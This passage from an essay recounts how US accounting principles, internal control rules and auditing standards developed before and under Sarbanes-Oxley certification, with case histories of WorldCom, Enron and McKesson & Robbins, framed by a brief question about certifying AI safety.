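# How accounting and internal control standards matured before Sarbanes-Oxley certification, and what that implies for AI safety

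## What does an executive certify under Sarbanes-Oxley, and which standards stand behind the signature?

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a United States federal law on corporate reporting and auditing, is best known for its certification duty. The chief executive and chief financial officer of every company that files regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator of US public companies since 1934, must each sign a statement about the company's annual report (Form 10-K) and quarterly reports (Form 10-Q). Each is personally accountable if the statement is false. Congress gave the SEC thirty days to bring the main certification into force. This was feasible because accountants, courts and regulators had been working on the statement's terms for most of a century, so officers, lawyers and auditors already mostly agreed on what they meant. Anyone who wants the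 head of an AI company to sign a comparable statement about safety has to ask what would define its terms.

### The oath of summer 2002

Executives first had to sign under an SEC order that predates the Act. After accounting scandals at several large companies, including the energy trader Enron, the SEC opened an investigation into the financial reporting of the largest companies it regulated. Its *Order Requiring the Filing of Sworn Statements*, dated 27 June 2002, covered listed companies with revenue above $1.2 billion. The top executive and top finance officer of each had to swear that its latest reports were materially true and complete, or explain under oath why they could not. The SEC's press release the next day quoted its chairman, Harvey Pitt, as wanting them to "swear that the numbers they've reported in their financial reports are correct", and put the number of companies at 945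 (SEC, 2002). The list attached to the order had 947 names, according to the SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Commission Order No. 4-460* (2002), and the agency used that figure from then on.

The SEC's *Statement Under Oath of Principal Executive Officer and Principal Financial Officer* (2002) is a short oath in which the officer attests that, to the best of his or her knowledge, no covered report contained an untrue statement of a material fact or omitted a material fact needed to keep the report from being misleading. The officer also declares whether he or she has reviewed the statement with the audit committee, the directors who oversee the company's auditors. After some officers added "as defined below" to the form, the SEC told all officers not to alter it, because it would treat a statement with any substantive change as an explanation instead of the required oath.

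CNN/Money (2002) reported on 31 July, the day after President Bush signed the Act, that Jeff Immelt and Keith Sherin had sworn to General Electric's results. A week before the 14 August deadline, only 87 of 704 companies had certified theirs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Few Firms Rushing to Certify Results*. The law firm Proskauer wrote that orders requiring such statements were rare and untested, so the consequences of ignoring one were uncertain. The SEC (2002) announced on 20 August that officers of 16 companies had filed explanations or other wording instead of the oath. Reports from 691 companies were due on the 14th, and only one company, then in bankruptcy liquidation, had neither filed nor obtained an extension, according to the reprint in Mondo Visione's *SEC Staff Completes Processing of CEO, CFO Statements*.

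Pitt declared the objectives achieved, but the count supports a more modest claim, since the staff sorted the statements by their wording and the officers swore only to what they knew. Still, nearly 700 pairs of executives signed sworn statements on seven weeks' notice. Presumably they could do so because the reports already existed, outside auditors had examined the annual ones, and their lawyers had used the word "material" for years.

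### Section 302: the statement in every report

Section 302 of the Act turned the one-off oath into a routine and lengthened it. The SEC had proposed a certification of its own on 14 June. The version in the Act replaced it, and the rules took effect on 29 August 2002. Under the SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), release 33-8124, each officer states that:

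1. he or she has reviewed the report;
2. to his or her knowledge, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits no material fact that readers need if the rest is not to mislead them;
3. to his or her knowledge, the financial statements and other financial information "fairly present in all material respects" the company's financial condition, results and cash flows;
4. the certifying officers are responsible for the company's "disclosure controls and procedures", have designed them so that material information reaches them, have evaluated them within the 90 days before filing, and have put their conclusions in the report;
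5. they have told the auditors and the audit committee about every significant deficiency and material weakness in internal controls, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in those controls;
6. they have indicated in the report whether internal controls changed significantly after the evaluation, including any corrective action.

No one may change the certification's wording or sign it for an officer under a power of attorney. The statement that the officer has reviewed the report can be understood in ordinary English, but the other statements depend on standards outside the form.

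A fact is *material* if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it important. The Supreme Court set that test for shareholder votes in TSC Industries v. Northway in 1976 and extended it to securities fraud in Basic v. Levinson in 1988. In its release, the SEC pointed to the two cases and to its own older rules, and gave no percentage. Suppose a company reports a pre-tax profit of $100 million. If a clerk booked one $200,000 sale twice, the profit is off by 0.2 per cent and investors would not care, but they would if the true profit was $90 million. If the true profit was $97 million and stock analysts had forecast $98 million, the error is only 3 per cent, but a careful lawyer would worry about it because it hid a missed forecast. Materiality is therefore a judgement, guided by decades of case law, and it allows an executive to sign without vouching for every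 invoice.

The words *fairly present* depend on more standards. Companies prepare their financial statements under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). These are standards, meaning rules that a recognised body has published so that two competent people who apply them to the same facts should reach about the same result. An independent accounting firm then audits the annual statements under a separate set of rules, generally accepted auditing standards (GAAS), and gives an opinion on whether the statements are fair under GAAP. Auditors test samples of the transactions, so they offer reasonable assurance, which is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee.

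The SEC wrote that Congress intended "fairly present" to mean "overall material accuracy and completeness", a broader standard than compliance with GAAP. Fair presentation covers the choice of suitable accounting policies, their proper application, disclosure that reflects the underlying transactions, and whatever else investors need for an accurate picture. The idea predates the 2002 Act. The SEC cited United States v. Simon, a 1969 federal appeals court decision, for the point that a company can present its figures in conformity with GAAP and still violate the antifraud laws.

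Even on the SEC's reading, certification still depends on detailed rules. Officers cannot choose and apply accounting policies unless there are policies to choose from, and the SEC referred its readers to a paragraph of the auditing standards and to an international accounting standard for guidance on fairness. GAAP is a minimum that an officer can meet and still certify falsely, but it is hard to see how an officer could certify with any confidence if GAAP did not exist.

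The SEC coined only one of the terms, *disclosure controls and procedures*, for these rules. It means the procedures for giving executives all the information the company must disclose, in time for them to decide what to publish. The older term, internal controls, concerned financial reporting and the safekeeping of assets. The SEC thought Congress wanted officers to vouch for non-financial information as well, so the new term also covers information such as a pending lawsuit or, for some businesses, an assessment of operational and regulatory risks.

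No standard existed for disclosure controls, and the SEC did not write one. It expected each company to develop a process that suited its own business. It recommended, but did not require, a committee to judge what was material, which might include the chief accountant, the general counsel and the heads of risk and investor relations. A company that neglected the procedures could face SEC action even if every report it published was accurate. From the autumn of 2002, officers were therefore signing conclusions about whether these controls were effective without a common measure of effectiveness, so two companies could both write "effective" and mean rather different things.

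Of all the clauses in the Act, this one comes closest to a certification without a standard. The company had to invent the process, but the officers knew what it had to produce because the SEC's existing forms and regulations listed what a company must disclose.

The certification rules did not define "internal controls." The SEC treated it as an existing term and referred officers to the auditing standards for its meaning. FindLaw's *Securities and Exchange Commission Requires Internal Control Report for Annual Reports* describes the resulting uncertainty about what management had to do. In mid-2003 the SEC replaced the phrase with "internal control over financial reporting" and defined the new term.

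### Section 404: the report on controls

Section 404 requires every annual report to include a report by management on internal control over financial reporting, meaning the procedures that give reasonable assurance that the financial statements are reliable. The company's auditor must then attest to management's report. In an attestation, an independent examiner reports on whether someone else's statement meets stated criteria. Here, management states that its controls work, and the auditor tests that statement.

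The SEC's first draft of the rules, in October 2002, set no criteria for judging internal control. It borrowed a definition of internal control from the auditing standards and let managers shape the report as they liked. Commenters objected that the auditing text helped auditors plan an audit but gave managers no measure for deciding whether their own controls were effective. The American Bar Association doubted that the rules could work without such a measure.

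The SEC's *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2003) requires managers to judge their controls against a "suitable, recognized control framework" and name it in the report. A framework is looser than a standard. It sets out the parts of a sound system and what to look for in each, but lets the company choose its procedures. To qualify, a framework must come from a body that has followed due process, including wide circulation for public comment. It must also be free from bias, permit reasonably consistent measurement, leave out nothing that would change the conclusion, and be relevant to financial reporting. Only the last of these requirements is specific to accounting. The SEC accepted the COSO framework, which a committee of US accounting and auditing bodies had published in 1992, and named Canadian and British texts that would also qualify.

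Under the rules, managers may not call the controls effective if they find even one material weakness, meaning a deficiency serious enough that a material misstatement could reasonably go undetected. The SEC took that definition from GAAS. Managers must state whether the controls are effective, and saying that nothing has come to their attention is not enough. The SEC was as permissive about evaluation methods as it had been about disclosure controls, because methods "will, and should, vary from company to company". But a company must keep evidence of how it designed and tested its controls, and merely asking the staff whether they work is generally not enough.

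Some commenters wanted the definition of internal control to cover risk management and corporate governance generally. The SEC declined because it read section 404 as a provision about financial reporting and worried about cost. It also noted that independent accountants had not traditionally tested controls beyond financial reporting. The attestation duty therefore extended about as far as the accountants' existing competence. Larger companies, broadly those with more than $75 million of publicly held shares, were to start with fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2004. In February 2004 the SEC moved that date to 15 November, more than two years after the Act, and the first round still proved expensive.

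The reach of the auditor's attestation requirement is still in dispute. It currently applies, with exceptions, to companies whose publicly held shares are worth $75 million or more. Mondaq's *The SEC's Proposed Simplification Of Filer Status* describes a 2026 proposal to keep it only for a redrawn top category of companies. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objected that going without attestation would become the default for about 81 per cent of the domestic companies in the SEC's analysis, though some of those are already exempt. Sagalow's *Should advisors even care if SEC green-lights semiannual reporting?* (2026) describes a separate proposal to let companies report half-yearly instead of quarterly, which would give their officers fewer reports to certify. A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) puts the final rules on the SEC's more advanced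 projects in early 2027.

### Section 906: the criminal certificate

Section 302 has no criminal penalty of its own. An officer who certifies falsely under it risks SEC action and private fraud suits, and the SEC pointed out that officers who sign reports already ran those risks. Section 906 requires a separate certificate, and certifying falsely under it can lead to prison. The chief executive and the chief financial officer must provide this written statement with every periodic report that contains financial statements. According to the text in vLex's *18 U.S.C. § 1350*, they certify that the report "fully complies" with the reporting requirements of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and that the information in it fairly presents, in all material respects, the company's financial condition and results.

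The maximum penalty depends on the officer's state of mind, as FindLaw's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* shows:

| State of mind | Maximum fine | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Certifies *knowing* that the report does not meet the requirements | $1 million | 10 years |
| *Willfully* certifies, knowing the same | $5 million | 20 years |

A court can impose the fine, the prison term or both. The section does not define "willfully". In federal criminal law the word generally means that the person also knew the conduct was unlawful. Knowing and willful violations are therefore hard to tell apart here, because an executive who knowingly signs a false certificate would probably also know that doing so is unlawful. It probably matters more that neither row covers an officer who was careless or one who was deceived by subordinates.

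Section 906 took effect on the day of signing, 30 July 2002, with no rules to explain it. The meaning of the phrase "fairly presents" was already settled, so the confusion that followed was mostly about how to submit the certificate. Companies submitted it in five different ways, and some sent it to the SEC as private correspondence. In 2003, after talks with the Department of Justice, the SEC made it a public exhibit to the report.

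A prosecutor who brings a case under section 906 has to prove that the report fell short and that the officer knew it when signing. Proving either requires a standard for compliant reports that existed at the time. If reasonable experts could have disagreed about whether the report complied, the officer has a defence, and investors have less reason to rely on the signature. How much of that standard had to be settled before investors could rely on a signature, and how much could have come later?

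## How did the United States arrive at generally accepted accounting principles?

Many of the accounting standards came after Congress first made company officers liable for false accounts, in 1933. At that time, American accountants had a guide to checking balance sheets and were still seeking agreement on five short principles. The body that writes today's GAAP opened forty years later. In the meantime, accountants replaced one stopgap with another, usually because a stock exchange or a regulator seemed about to write the rules for them.

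### Guidance for bankers

In the early twentieth century, American companies kept accounts mainly for their own managers. But a bank that lent against a warehouse of goods had to know whether the goods were there and what they might sell for. In 1917 the American Institute of Accountants (the Institute, renamed the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, or AICPA, in 1957) wrote a memorandum on balance-sheet audits at the request of the Federal Trade Commission. The Federal Reserve Board published it as *Uniform Accounting*, for companies seeking bank loans. Moussalli, an accounting professor who compiled a timeline of the profession, counts it as the first guidance from any professional accounting body.

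Despite the title, most of the text was about how to examine a balance sheet. The Institute and the Board issued a revision, *Verification of Financial Statements*, in 1929. In *What Are Accounting Principles?* (1951), Earle King, a later chief accountant of the SEC, searched the revision for anything definite enough to count as a principle and found a few. A company should value its inventory at the lower of cost or market price, and set aside reserves for customers who might not pay and for depreciation of its plant.

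The Institute took no side on revaluing assets. A company that had bought a factory for $1 million could record it at $3 million based on an appraisal, as long as it mentioned the appraisal. Its shareholders would then look $2 million richer, although no money had come in. According to Carman Blough's *Development of Accounting Principles in the United States* (1967), such write-ups were common in the 1920s, and accountants often accepted them with doubtful appraisals or none at all. Blough was the SEC's first chief accountant and later directed the Institute's research, so he saw most of this history from the inside and had a stake in how it looked.

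Nobody had to follow the bulletins. State company laws rarely required audited accounts (Zeff 2021, *Evolution of U.S. Regulation and the Standard-Setting Process for Financial Reporting*).

### The letter to the Stock Exchange

In 1926 William Ripley, a Harvard economist, attacked the thin accounts that companies gave their shareholders and called on the Federal Trade Commission to act. George May, senior partner of the accounting firm Price, Waterhouse & Co., feared a government takeover of accounting. According to Zeff, May spent the next few years trying to get the New York Stock Exchange to work with the Institute, and the Exchange became receptive after the crash of 1929. The Institute then formed a committee of senior partners from the six largest audit firms, chaired by May.

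In a letter of 22 September 1932, published in the American Institute of Accountants' *Audits of Corporate Accounts* (1934), May's committee explained that nobody could revalue a large industrial business every year. Accountants instead used conventions to decide how much of each year's spending to charge against that year's profit and how much to carry forward as an asset. The resulting balance sheet did not show what a company was worth on a given day, though investors thought it did. Accountants also applied the conventions differently, and the depreciation charge for a given year could vary by 100 per cent or more depending on the method.

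The letter's other example was the rule that a company should state inventory at the lower of cost or market. Suppose a company holds two products that cost $100,000 each to make, and one would now sell for $80,000 and the other for $130,000. Applying the rule to each product separately values the inventory at $180,000. Applying it to the inventory as a whole gives $200,000, because the total cost of $200,000 is below the total market value of $210,000. Both methods follow the rule, but the second gives a profit $20,000 higher.

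May's committee saw two solutions. A competent authority could impose detailed rules on every company, as regulators already did for railroads, or each company could choose its own methods, disclose them and use them consistently. The committee called the case against detailed rules for industrial companies overwhelming. It chose disclosure because it thought an investor who knew a company's method, and knew that it had not changed, could accept whichever method the company used. Disclosure helps an investor follow one company from year to year, but it is much less useful for choosing between two companies. King later complained that a comparison of earnings per share means little unless both companies used substantially the same principles.

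The committee did propose five principles for everyone:

1. A company should not count a profit until it has realised it, normally by making a sale.
2. It should not use capital surplus, such as money that shareholders paid in above the face value of their shares, to absorb costs that belong in the income account.
3. Profits that a subsidiary earned before the parent bought it are not the parent's profits.
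4. Dividends on a company's own shares, when the company itself holds them, are not income.
5. A company should show money that its officers, employees and affiliates owe it separately from other debts.

Each of the five principles ruled out one way of making accounts look better than they should, but none addressed the harder questions about depreciation and inventory that the letter had raised. In January 1933 Richard Whitney, the Exchange's president, asked every listed company to have its auditors say whether its accounts were in any respect inconsistent with the five. Most of the companies that regularly employed auditors replied, and by October the Exchange's committee thought the principles "so generally accepted" that every listed company should follow them or tell its shareholders that it did not. The committee based its judgment of general acceptance on the existing practice of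 companies that already paid for audits.

The Exchange never put the full disclosure plan into effect. Blough thought this was because the SEC soon collected much the same information. The new wording for the auditor's certificate lasted, however. From 1934, auditors stated whether a company's accounts "fairly present, in accordance with accepted principles of accounting," its position and results. Since 2002, chief executives have also used a version of the phrase "fairly present" in their certifications.

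### Liability arrives

Congress had moved faster than the accountants. It passed the Securities Act of 1933 to give investors "full and fair disclosure" (U.S. Congress, 1933). The Act required a company that offered securities to the public to file a registration statement with a balance sheet and a profit and loss statement, both certified by an independent accountant. The company's principal executive, financial and accounting officers and a majority of its directors must sign the registration statement (OpenJurist, *15 USC 77f*).

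Section 11 of the 1933 Act let investors sue the signers of a registration statement, the directors and the certifying accountant if the statement contained a material falsehood or omission. The company had almost no defence. An officer could avoid liability by proving that he had investigated reasonably and had good reason to believe the statement true. For figures that the independent accountant had certified, he had to show only that he had no reasonable ground to doubt them. An officer who could not judge the accounts himself therefore had a strong reason to want a respectable auditor to certify them. Wilful falsehood was a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

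The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC and extended the disclosure duties to companies already listed on an exchange. It let the SEC require independent certificates from them too, and the SEC did so. Investors who relied on a false statement in a filed report could sue whoever had made it, unless that person had acted in good faith without knowing it was false.

Neither Act specified the accounting principles that truthful accounts should follow. Congress listed the items it wanted disclosed and gave the regulator power to prescribe accounting methods, including those for valuing assets and calculating depreciation. According to Moussalli, leading accountants had successfully opposed proposals for the government to audit public companies. Private accountants got the audit work, while the government kept final authority over the accounting rules.

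For a year, Blough recalled, few companies offered securities under the 1933 Act. He blamed fear of the penalties and a sluggish market, which are hard to separate because 1933 was a bad year to sell shares anyway. The fear had eased by the first half of 1935, when more than 2,500 listed companies registered with the SEC, each filing at least three years of income statements. Anyone could buy copies of these filings for ten cents a page.

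More than 600 of these companies at first refused to make their sales and cost of sales public. After hearings, the SEC told them that investors needed the figures. Analysts could now compare the accounts of well-known companies, and they discovered how much the methods differed. The differences were old, but nobody outside the companies had been able to see them. Blough traced much of the later pressure for common principles to those six months.

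### "Substantial authoritative support"

The SEC itself settled one question of principle early, which was whether companies could write up the value of their assets. One of its first commissioners had spent years investigating electricity holding companies that wrote up their assets and then collapsed, and he persuaded his colleagues to refuse write-ups from the first case. Blough knew of only two exceptions in the next three decades.

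The commissioners were divided on almost everything else. Two of them, both lawyers, wanted the SEC to write and impose a set of accounting principles. Blough, as chief accountant, argued that practising accountants knew the problems better. In the autumn of 1937 he told the Institute's members that the SEC would narrow the differences in accounting practice if the profession did not. The American Accounting Association, made up mostly of professors, had already complained in 1936 that accountants were certifying the correctness of accounts when "no satisfactory criteria of correctness and adequacy have been agreed to".

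The SEC began publishing accounting opinions in April 1937 to encourage uniform practice (SEC, 1968). It also let some companies keep questionable figures if they explained them in a note. According to the SEC Historical Society's *Substantial Authoritative Support*, the case of the utility Northern States Power severely strained this policy.

The commissioners compromised in Accounting Series Release No. 4, issued on 25 April 1938, which covered disagreements between a company and the SEC over material items. If the company's method had no "substantial authoritative support", the SEC would presume the accounts misleading, whatever the notes disclosed. If the method had such support and the SEC had never published a view on it, the company could keep its figures and explain them. If the SEC or its chief accountant had already published a contrary view, the company had to change its figures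 even if its method had such support.

The release did not define what counted as support, and the SEC kept the right to decide. But it gave companies and auditors a test they could apply before filing. It also gave the Institute a reason to start issuing statements, since the SEC could treat the Institute's recommendations as authoritative.

### Brush fires: the Committee on Accounting Procedure, 1939–59

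Partners at several large accounting firms saw that if their firms agreed on a principle and the SEC accepted their agreement as authoritative, the principle would reach most listed companies through the firms' audits. In the autumn of 1938 the Institute set up an enlarged committee, the Committee on Accounting Procedure, with 21 members and a half-time research director. The firms paid for it in equal shares.

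At its first meeting, the committee considered writing a comprehensive statement of accounting principles. Members thought this might take five years and doubted that the SEC would wait, so they took up the most contested topics one at a time. Some of them described this as putting out brush fires before they spread. The committee issued 51 Accounting Research Bulletins between 1939 and 1959.

The choice was sensible given the threat they faced, but every later dispute had to start more or less from scratch. Bulletins needed a two-thirds majority and were not binding. Their authority depended on "general acceptability", although the SEC's accounting staff tended to enforce them. One early question was how to treat the leftover costs of an old bond issue when a company replaces it with a new one. The committee considered three methods. It called one permissible but open to objection, said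 another had considerable support but did not insist on it, and rejected the third.

King judged that at most a third of the 37 bulletins after the first three were unequivocal. The rest used phrases such as "might well be adopted". King spoke for a regulator that wanted firmer rules, but Blough, on the other side, conceded much the same. He said members had compromised to reach a two-thirds majority, or had feared that companies would reject a bulletin that condemned an established practice. Blough thought companies usually complied almost at once when the Institute spoke clearly.

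The committee returned to the comprehensive statement in 1949 but gave up, and Blough called the results highly unsatisfactory to everyone concerned. In 1953 it instead published a consolidated revision of its earlier bulletins. By then the large firms disagreed about whether companies should all use the same method or keep some freedom to choose, and about how to account for inflation, mergers, deferred taxes and pensions.

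Leonard Spacek, the managing partner of Arthur Andersen & Co., made the quarrel public by telling audiences that financial statements rested on antiquated principles and, in 1957, accusing the committee of yielding to industry pressure. According to Zeff's *The Work of the Special Committee on Research Program* (2001), the Institute investigated and cleared its committees, then tried to expel him. Zeff relies heavily on Spacek's own papers and recollections, so this account may make the Institute's motives look worse than they were. But Alvin Jennings, who became the Institute's president that autumn and disliked Spacek's campaign, also concluded that the committee was not working. He wanted a research organisation to examine the basic assumptions of accounting before anyone issued more rules.

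### The Accounting Principles Board and the 7 per cent credit, 1959–73

The Accounting Principles Board replaced the committee in 1959. Its members included finance executives and professors as well as practising accountants, and it had a research division. The plan was to work from a few basic assumptions, or postulates, to broad principles and then to specific rules.

The plan failed within three years. In 1962, Maurice Moonitz, the Berkeley professor who ran the research, and his colleague Robert Sprouse recommended that companies report some assets at current instead of historical values. Eight of the nine advisers who published comments on the study were lukewarm or hostile, including the SEC's chief accountant and two of his predecessors (Zeff 1999, *Evolution of the Conceptual Framework for Business Enterprises in the United States*). The Board declared the research "too radically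 different" from existing practice to accept and went back to ruling case by case, as the old committee had done.

A tax law then put it in direct conflict with the government. In 1962 Congress tried to encourage investment by letting companies subtract 7 per cent of the price of new equipment from their tax bills. A company that bought a machine for $1,000,000 and expected to use it for ten years would pay $70,000 less in tax. The accounting would not change the cash saved, but the company's accountants would have to decide when to count the saving as profit.

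| | Count the credit at once | Spread it over the machine's life |
|---|---|---|
| Added to profit in the year of purchase | $70,000 | $7,000 |
| Added in each of the next nine years | $0 | $7,000 |
| Total over ten years | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| First-year profit, if the company otherwise earns $500,000 | $570,000 | $507,000 |

The argument for spreading the credit over the machine's life was that a company makes money by using a machine, not by buying one, so the credit works like a discount on the price. The argument for recording it all at once was that the tax saving was real and belonged to the year in which the company received it. The difference in reported profit also depends on how the company invests. If it buys an identical machine every year, the spreading method adds $7,000 in the first year, $14,000 in the second, and so on, until both methods add $70,000 in the tenth year.

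In its second Opinion, in 1962, the Board required companies to spread the credit. According to Moussalli's timeline, corporate managers, the Treasury and many members of Congress overwhelmingly opposed this requirement. They wanted the incentive to increase reported profits immediately. By 1964 the SEC had told companies they need not follow the Opinion, and the Board gave in and accepted both methods. Two identical companies could now report first-year profits that differed by 12 per cent, and the officers and auditors of both could truthfully say the accounts followed GAAP.

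The Board took up the investment credit again in 1967 and 1971 and lost both times. In 1971 Congress wrote into law that no company had to use a particular method of accounting for it. Charles Horngren, a professor who served on the Board, compared it to lower management working under the SEC. He thought critics blamed the Board for timidity when it had no assurance of support from above. The SEC's chief accountant disagreed and called the relationship a partnership. Horngren's description fits the investment credit better.

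The Board's members were part-time, and many came from the firms whose clients its rules affected. In 1970 its Opinions on mergers and goodwill were so controversial that three of the eight largest accounting firms told the Institute they had lost confidence in the Board.

### The FASB, from 1973

A study group appointed by the Institute recommended a different kind of body, and the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) opened in 1973. Its members worked full time and cut their ties with their former employers. A separate foundation appointed them and raised the board's money, at first mostly through contributions from accounting firms and companies.

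The FASB also had formal backing that its two predecessors had lacked. In Accounting Series Release No. 150, in December 1973, the SEC announced that it would treat the FASB's standards as having substantial authoritative support, and practices contrary to them as having none. Where the FASB had issued a standard, this settled the question that Release No. 4 had left open. In the same year the Institute began enforcing an ethics rule that barred auditors from certifying that accounts followed GAAP if the accounts departed materially from the FASB's standards, unless following the standards would have made the accounts misleading.

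The FASB also tried to write the general statement that the 1938 committee had declined to write. It published six statements of basic concepts between 1978 and 1985, but Zeff calls the result incomplete. The 1938 committee's estimate that the work would take five years therefore looks optimistic, even for a full-time staff, although the FASB was writing specific standards at the same time.

None of this ended the lobbying. In 1978 the SEC overruled the FASB on how oil and gas companies should account for exploration costs. From the 1990s, companies and banks that disliked a standard increasingly took their complaints to Congress. The FASB wanted companies to deduct the value of employee stock options from profit, but industry and Congress forced it to back down in 1995. It did not impose the requirement until 2004, so the first executives to certify under Sarbanes-Oxley could leave most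 option pay out of their companies' expenses and still comply with GAAP.

### GAAP in 2001 and 2002

By the time of the Enron scandal, GAAP was large, detailed and somewhat disorganized. It included surviving bulletins of the old committee, Opinions of the Accounting Principles Board, the FASB's own standards, and answers that a task force set up by the FASB in 1984 had given to narrow questions. The SEC's staff added published guidance, as well as what Zeff calls "silent GAAP", interpretations that companies sometimes first heard in meetings about their own filings. The FASB did not gather its rules into a single codification until 2009, so officers who certified their accounts in August 2002 relied on accountants who knew where to find the rules.

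The case of WorldCom, a telephone company, shows that a clear accounting rule can make a false entry hard to defend but cannot reveal it. WorldCom paid other telephone companies to carry its customers' calls. These fees bought nothing that would last, so under GAAP they were an expense of the period in which WorldCom used the lines. Its managers instead recorded about $3.8 billion of them as long-term assets, as if the company had been building a network. If a company treats $100 million of such fees as an asset with a ten-year life, it reports $10 million of cost in a full year and leaves the other $90 million out of that year's costs. Once internal auditors had found WorldCom's entries, no serious accountant defended them.

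Enron moved assets and debts into separate entities that it had set up for the purpose. Under the guidance then in force, a sponsor could leave such an entity off its balance sheet if an independent investor controlled it and had put in equity worth at least 3 per cent of its assets. For example, if that investor put $3 million into an entity with $100 million of assets and the entity borrowed the other $97 million, the sponsor's balance sheet would show none of that debt, even if the sponsor had promised to cover the losses.

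Enron arranged its deals to meet the 3 per cent threshold, but some fell short, which is partly why it had to restate its earnings back to 1997. Enron therefore does not show that a company can follow every rule and still deceive everyone, though it does show that a determined company can use a precise threshold to work out exactly how little it has to do. In January 2003 the FASB replaced the test with one that depends mainly on who bears an entity's losses.

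An officer at WorldCom could have known that the accounts were false by comparing the entries with the rule. For many of Enron's deals, an officer would have had to ask whether accounts that met the threshold still gave investors a fair picture. A certification limited to GAAP compliance would have covered WorldCom well and Enron badly, which helps explain why the SEC read "fairly present" more broadly in 2002.

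Congress let the private sector keep writing accounting rules. Section 108 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act allows the SEC to recognise a private body's principles as "generally accepted" if the body meets certain conditions. It must have a board of trustees that serves the public interest, and a majority of the trustees must be people who do not work for an accounting firm and have not done so in the previous two years. The body must be able to change its principles promptly by majority vote, and must consider how to keep them current and whether to converge them with international standards. Congress also told the SEC to study whether the country should base its accounting more on principles and less on detailed rules.

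The Act also funds a recognised standard-setter through a compulsory fee on public companies, so it no longer has to ask for donations from the firms and companies that follow its rules. On 25 April 2003 the SEC found that the FASB and its parent foundation met the conditions for recognition, and the Congressional Research Service (2025) still describes the FASB as the SEC's designated authority for GAAP.

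## How did auditors get common standards, and who enforced them?

WorldCom's outside auditor never found the false entries in the company's accounts. Accounting principles settle what a company's accounts should show, but investors also need an independent auditor to check that the goods, debts and sales behind the figures are real, and some idea of how thorough the check was. American auditors had no agreed minimum for these checks until 1939, when they adopted one because a drug company had reported about $19 million of goods and customer debts that did not exist.

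### A licence to practise

Accountants organised themselves long before they agreed on how to audit. They founded their first national body, the American Association of Public Accountants, in 1887. In 1896 New York created the title of certified public accountant (CPA) and reserved it for people who met the state's requirements, though others could still practise without it. By 1921 every state had a CPA law, according to Moussalli.

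At first, each state set its own test. In 1917 the Institute, which had grown out of the 1887 association, offered the states a common written examination, but only three state boards accepted. Most states used it by 1937 and all of them by 1952, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Accounting and Auditing in the 1930s*. The examination tested candidates' knowledge but did not control how they carried out audits. Time's *After McKesson's* described the functions of the country's 17,000 or so CPAs as "virtually unregulated by law".

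The Institute was poorly placed to fill the gap because it was a voluntary body and its leaders had a low opinion of the state certificate. *I Ask the Profession to Stand Still* (Doron, 2011) recounts how the leaders asked Congress in 1919 to recognise the Institute's members as superior to CPAs. A rival society formed in 1921, and the two merged only in 1936. At the hearings on the 1933 Securities Act, Colonel Arthur Carter of the New York state society answered "Our conscience" when a senator asked him who audited the auditors.

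The SEC did not want to rely on auditors' consciences, but its rule added little. According to the SEC's *Accounting Series Releases* (1968), its chief accountant reminded auditors in 1938 that they must not omit "any procedure which independent public accountants would ordinarily employ". The legal standard for an audit was therefore whatever auditors ordinarily did, which did not usually include counting inventory.

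### The crude drugs of McKesson & Robbins

Philip Musica had learned early that lenders rarely inspected their collateral. *Auditing Cases That Made A Difference* (Foster and Strauch, 2009) describes how he borrowed against crates of imported human hair, which wigmakers then prized. In 1913 a suspicious bank had the crates opened. Musica had invoiced them at $370,000, but they held barbershop sweepings worth about $250.

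By 1923 Musica was calling himself Dr F. Donald Coster and claiming an invented doctorate from Heidelberg. In 1926 he bought McKesson & Robbins, an old and respected drug company. Two of his brothers worked there under false names, one as assistant treasurer and the other in charge of stock. A third brother, Arthur, worked outside the company. Price, Waterhouse & Co., the leading audit firm of the day, had audited Musica's businesses since 1925.

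The fraud was a pretended foreign trade in crude drugs, the raw materials of medicines. In a confidential letter to its members, the American Institute of Accountants (1939) set out how it worked:

1. McKesson "bought" drugs from five Canadian suppliers, who supposedly stored them until McKesson found a customer.
2. An agent, W. W. Smith & Co., "sold" the drugs to foreign customers and guaranteed McKesson against bad debts up to $900,000.
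3. Manning & Company, supposedly a private Canadian finance house, "collected" the customers' money and "paid" the suppliers.

All seven of these firms were shells. According to Foster and Strauch, Arthur wrote their letters in Brooklyn, using a separate typewriter for each firm, and had most of the letters mailed from Montreal. McKesson's ordinary clerks entered the invented trades in the same books as the real ones, and the invented assets grew year by year.

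| Balance sheet, 31 December 1937 | Reported | Invented, roughly | Share invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventories | $44.3 million | $10 million | 23% |
| Debts owed by customers | $25.8 million | $9 million | 35% |

Time put the fictitious share of the company's total assets, $86.6 million, at about a quarter.

The auditors charged 21,000 hours for the 1937 audit. They checked the stock lists against the stock records, the prices against invoices and trade journals, and the customers' balances against shipping papers and later payments. They saw the agent's contract, a credit report on its guarantor and the board minutes approving Manning as a depository. The five suppliers wrote directly to the auditors' office to confirm how much stock they were holding, and company officials signed certificates for its quantity and condition.

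Almost all of these checks compared one document with another, and the Musicas controlled both. Because the customers were invented, their payment records were excellent. The crude drug business showed no bad debts, and when the scandal broke a Price Waterhouse man protested that it was "the best-run department in the business", according to Time's *Price, Water-house Pays*. The auditors had discussed writing to the customers, but Musica asked them not to. They agreed because the accounts looked healthy and carried a guarantee, although the guarantee covered only a tenth of the invented debts.

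Julian Thompson, the company's treasurer, exposed the fraud in late 1938 after he found that the credit report was forged. Musica killed himself that December.

Foster and Strauch think the auditors, Price Waterhouse, had followed the accepted standards of their day. In its summary of the hearings it had ordered on 29 December 1938, the SEC (1940) accepted that the firm had mostly gone through the customary steps, but found that it had done so without the vigilance and curiosity that professional work requires. Both judgements can be right, and auditors later distinguished between procedures, which are the steps an auditor takes, and standards, which govern how well the auditor carries them out. Price Waterhouse repaid more than $500,000 in fees.

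### Counting the stock and writing to the debtors

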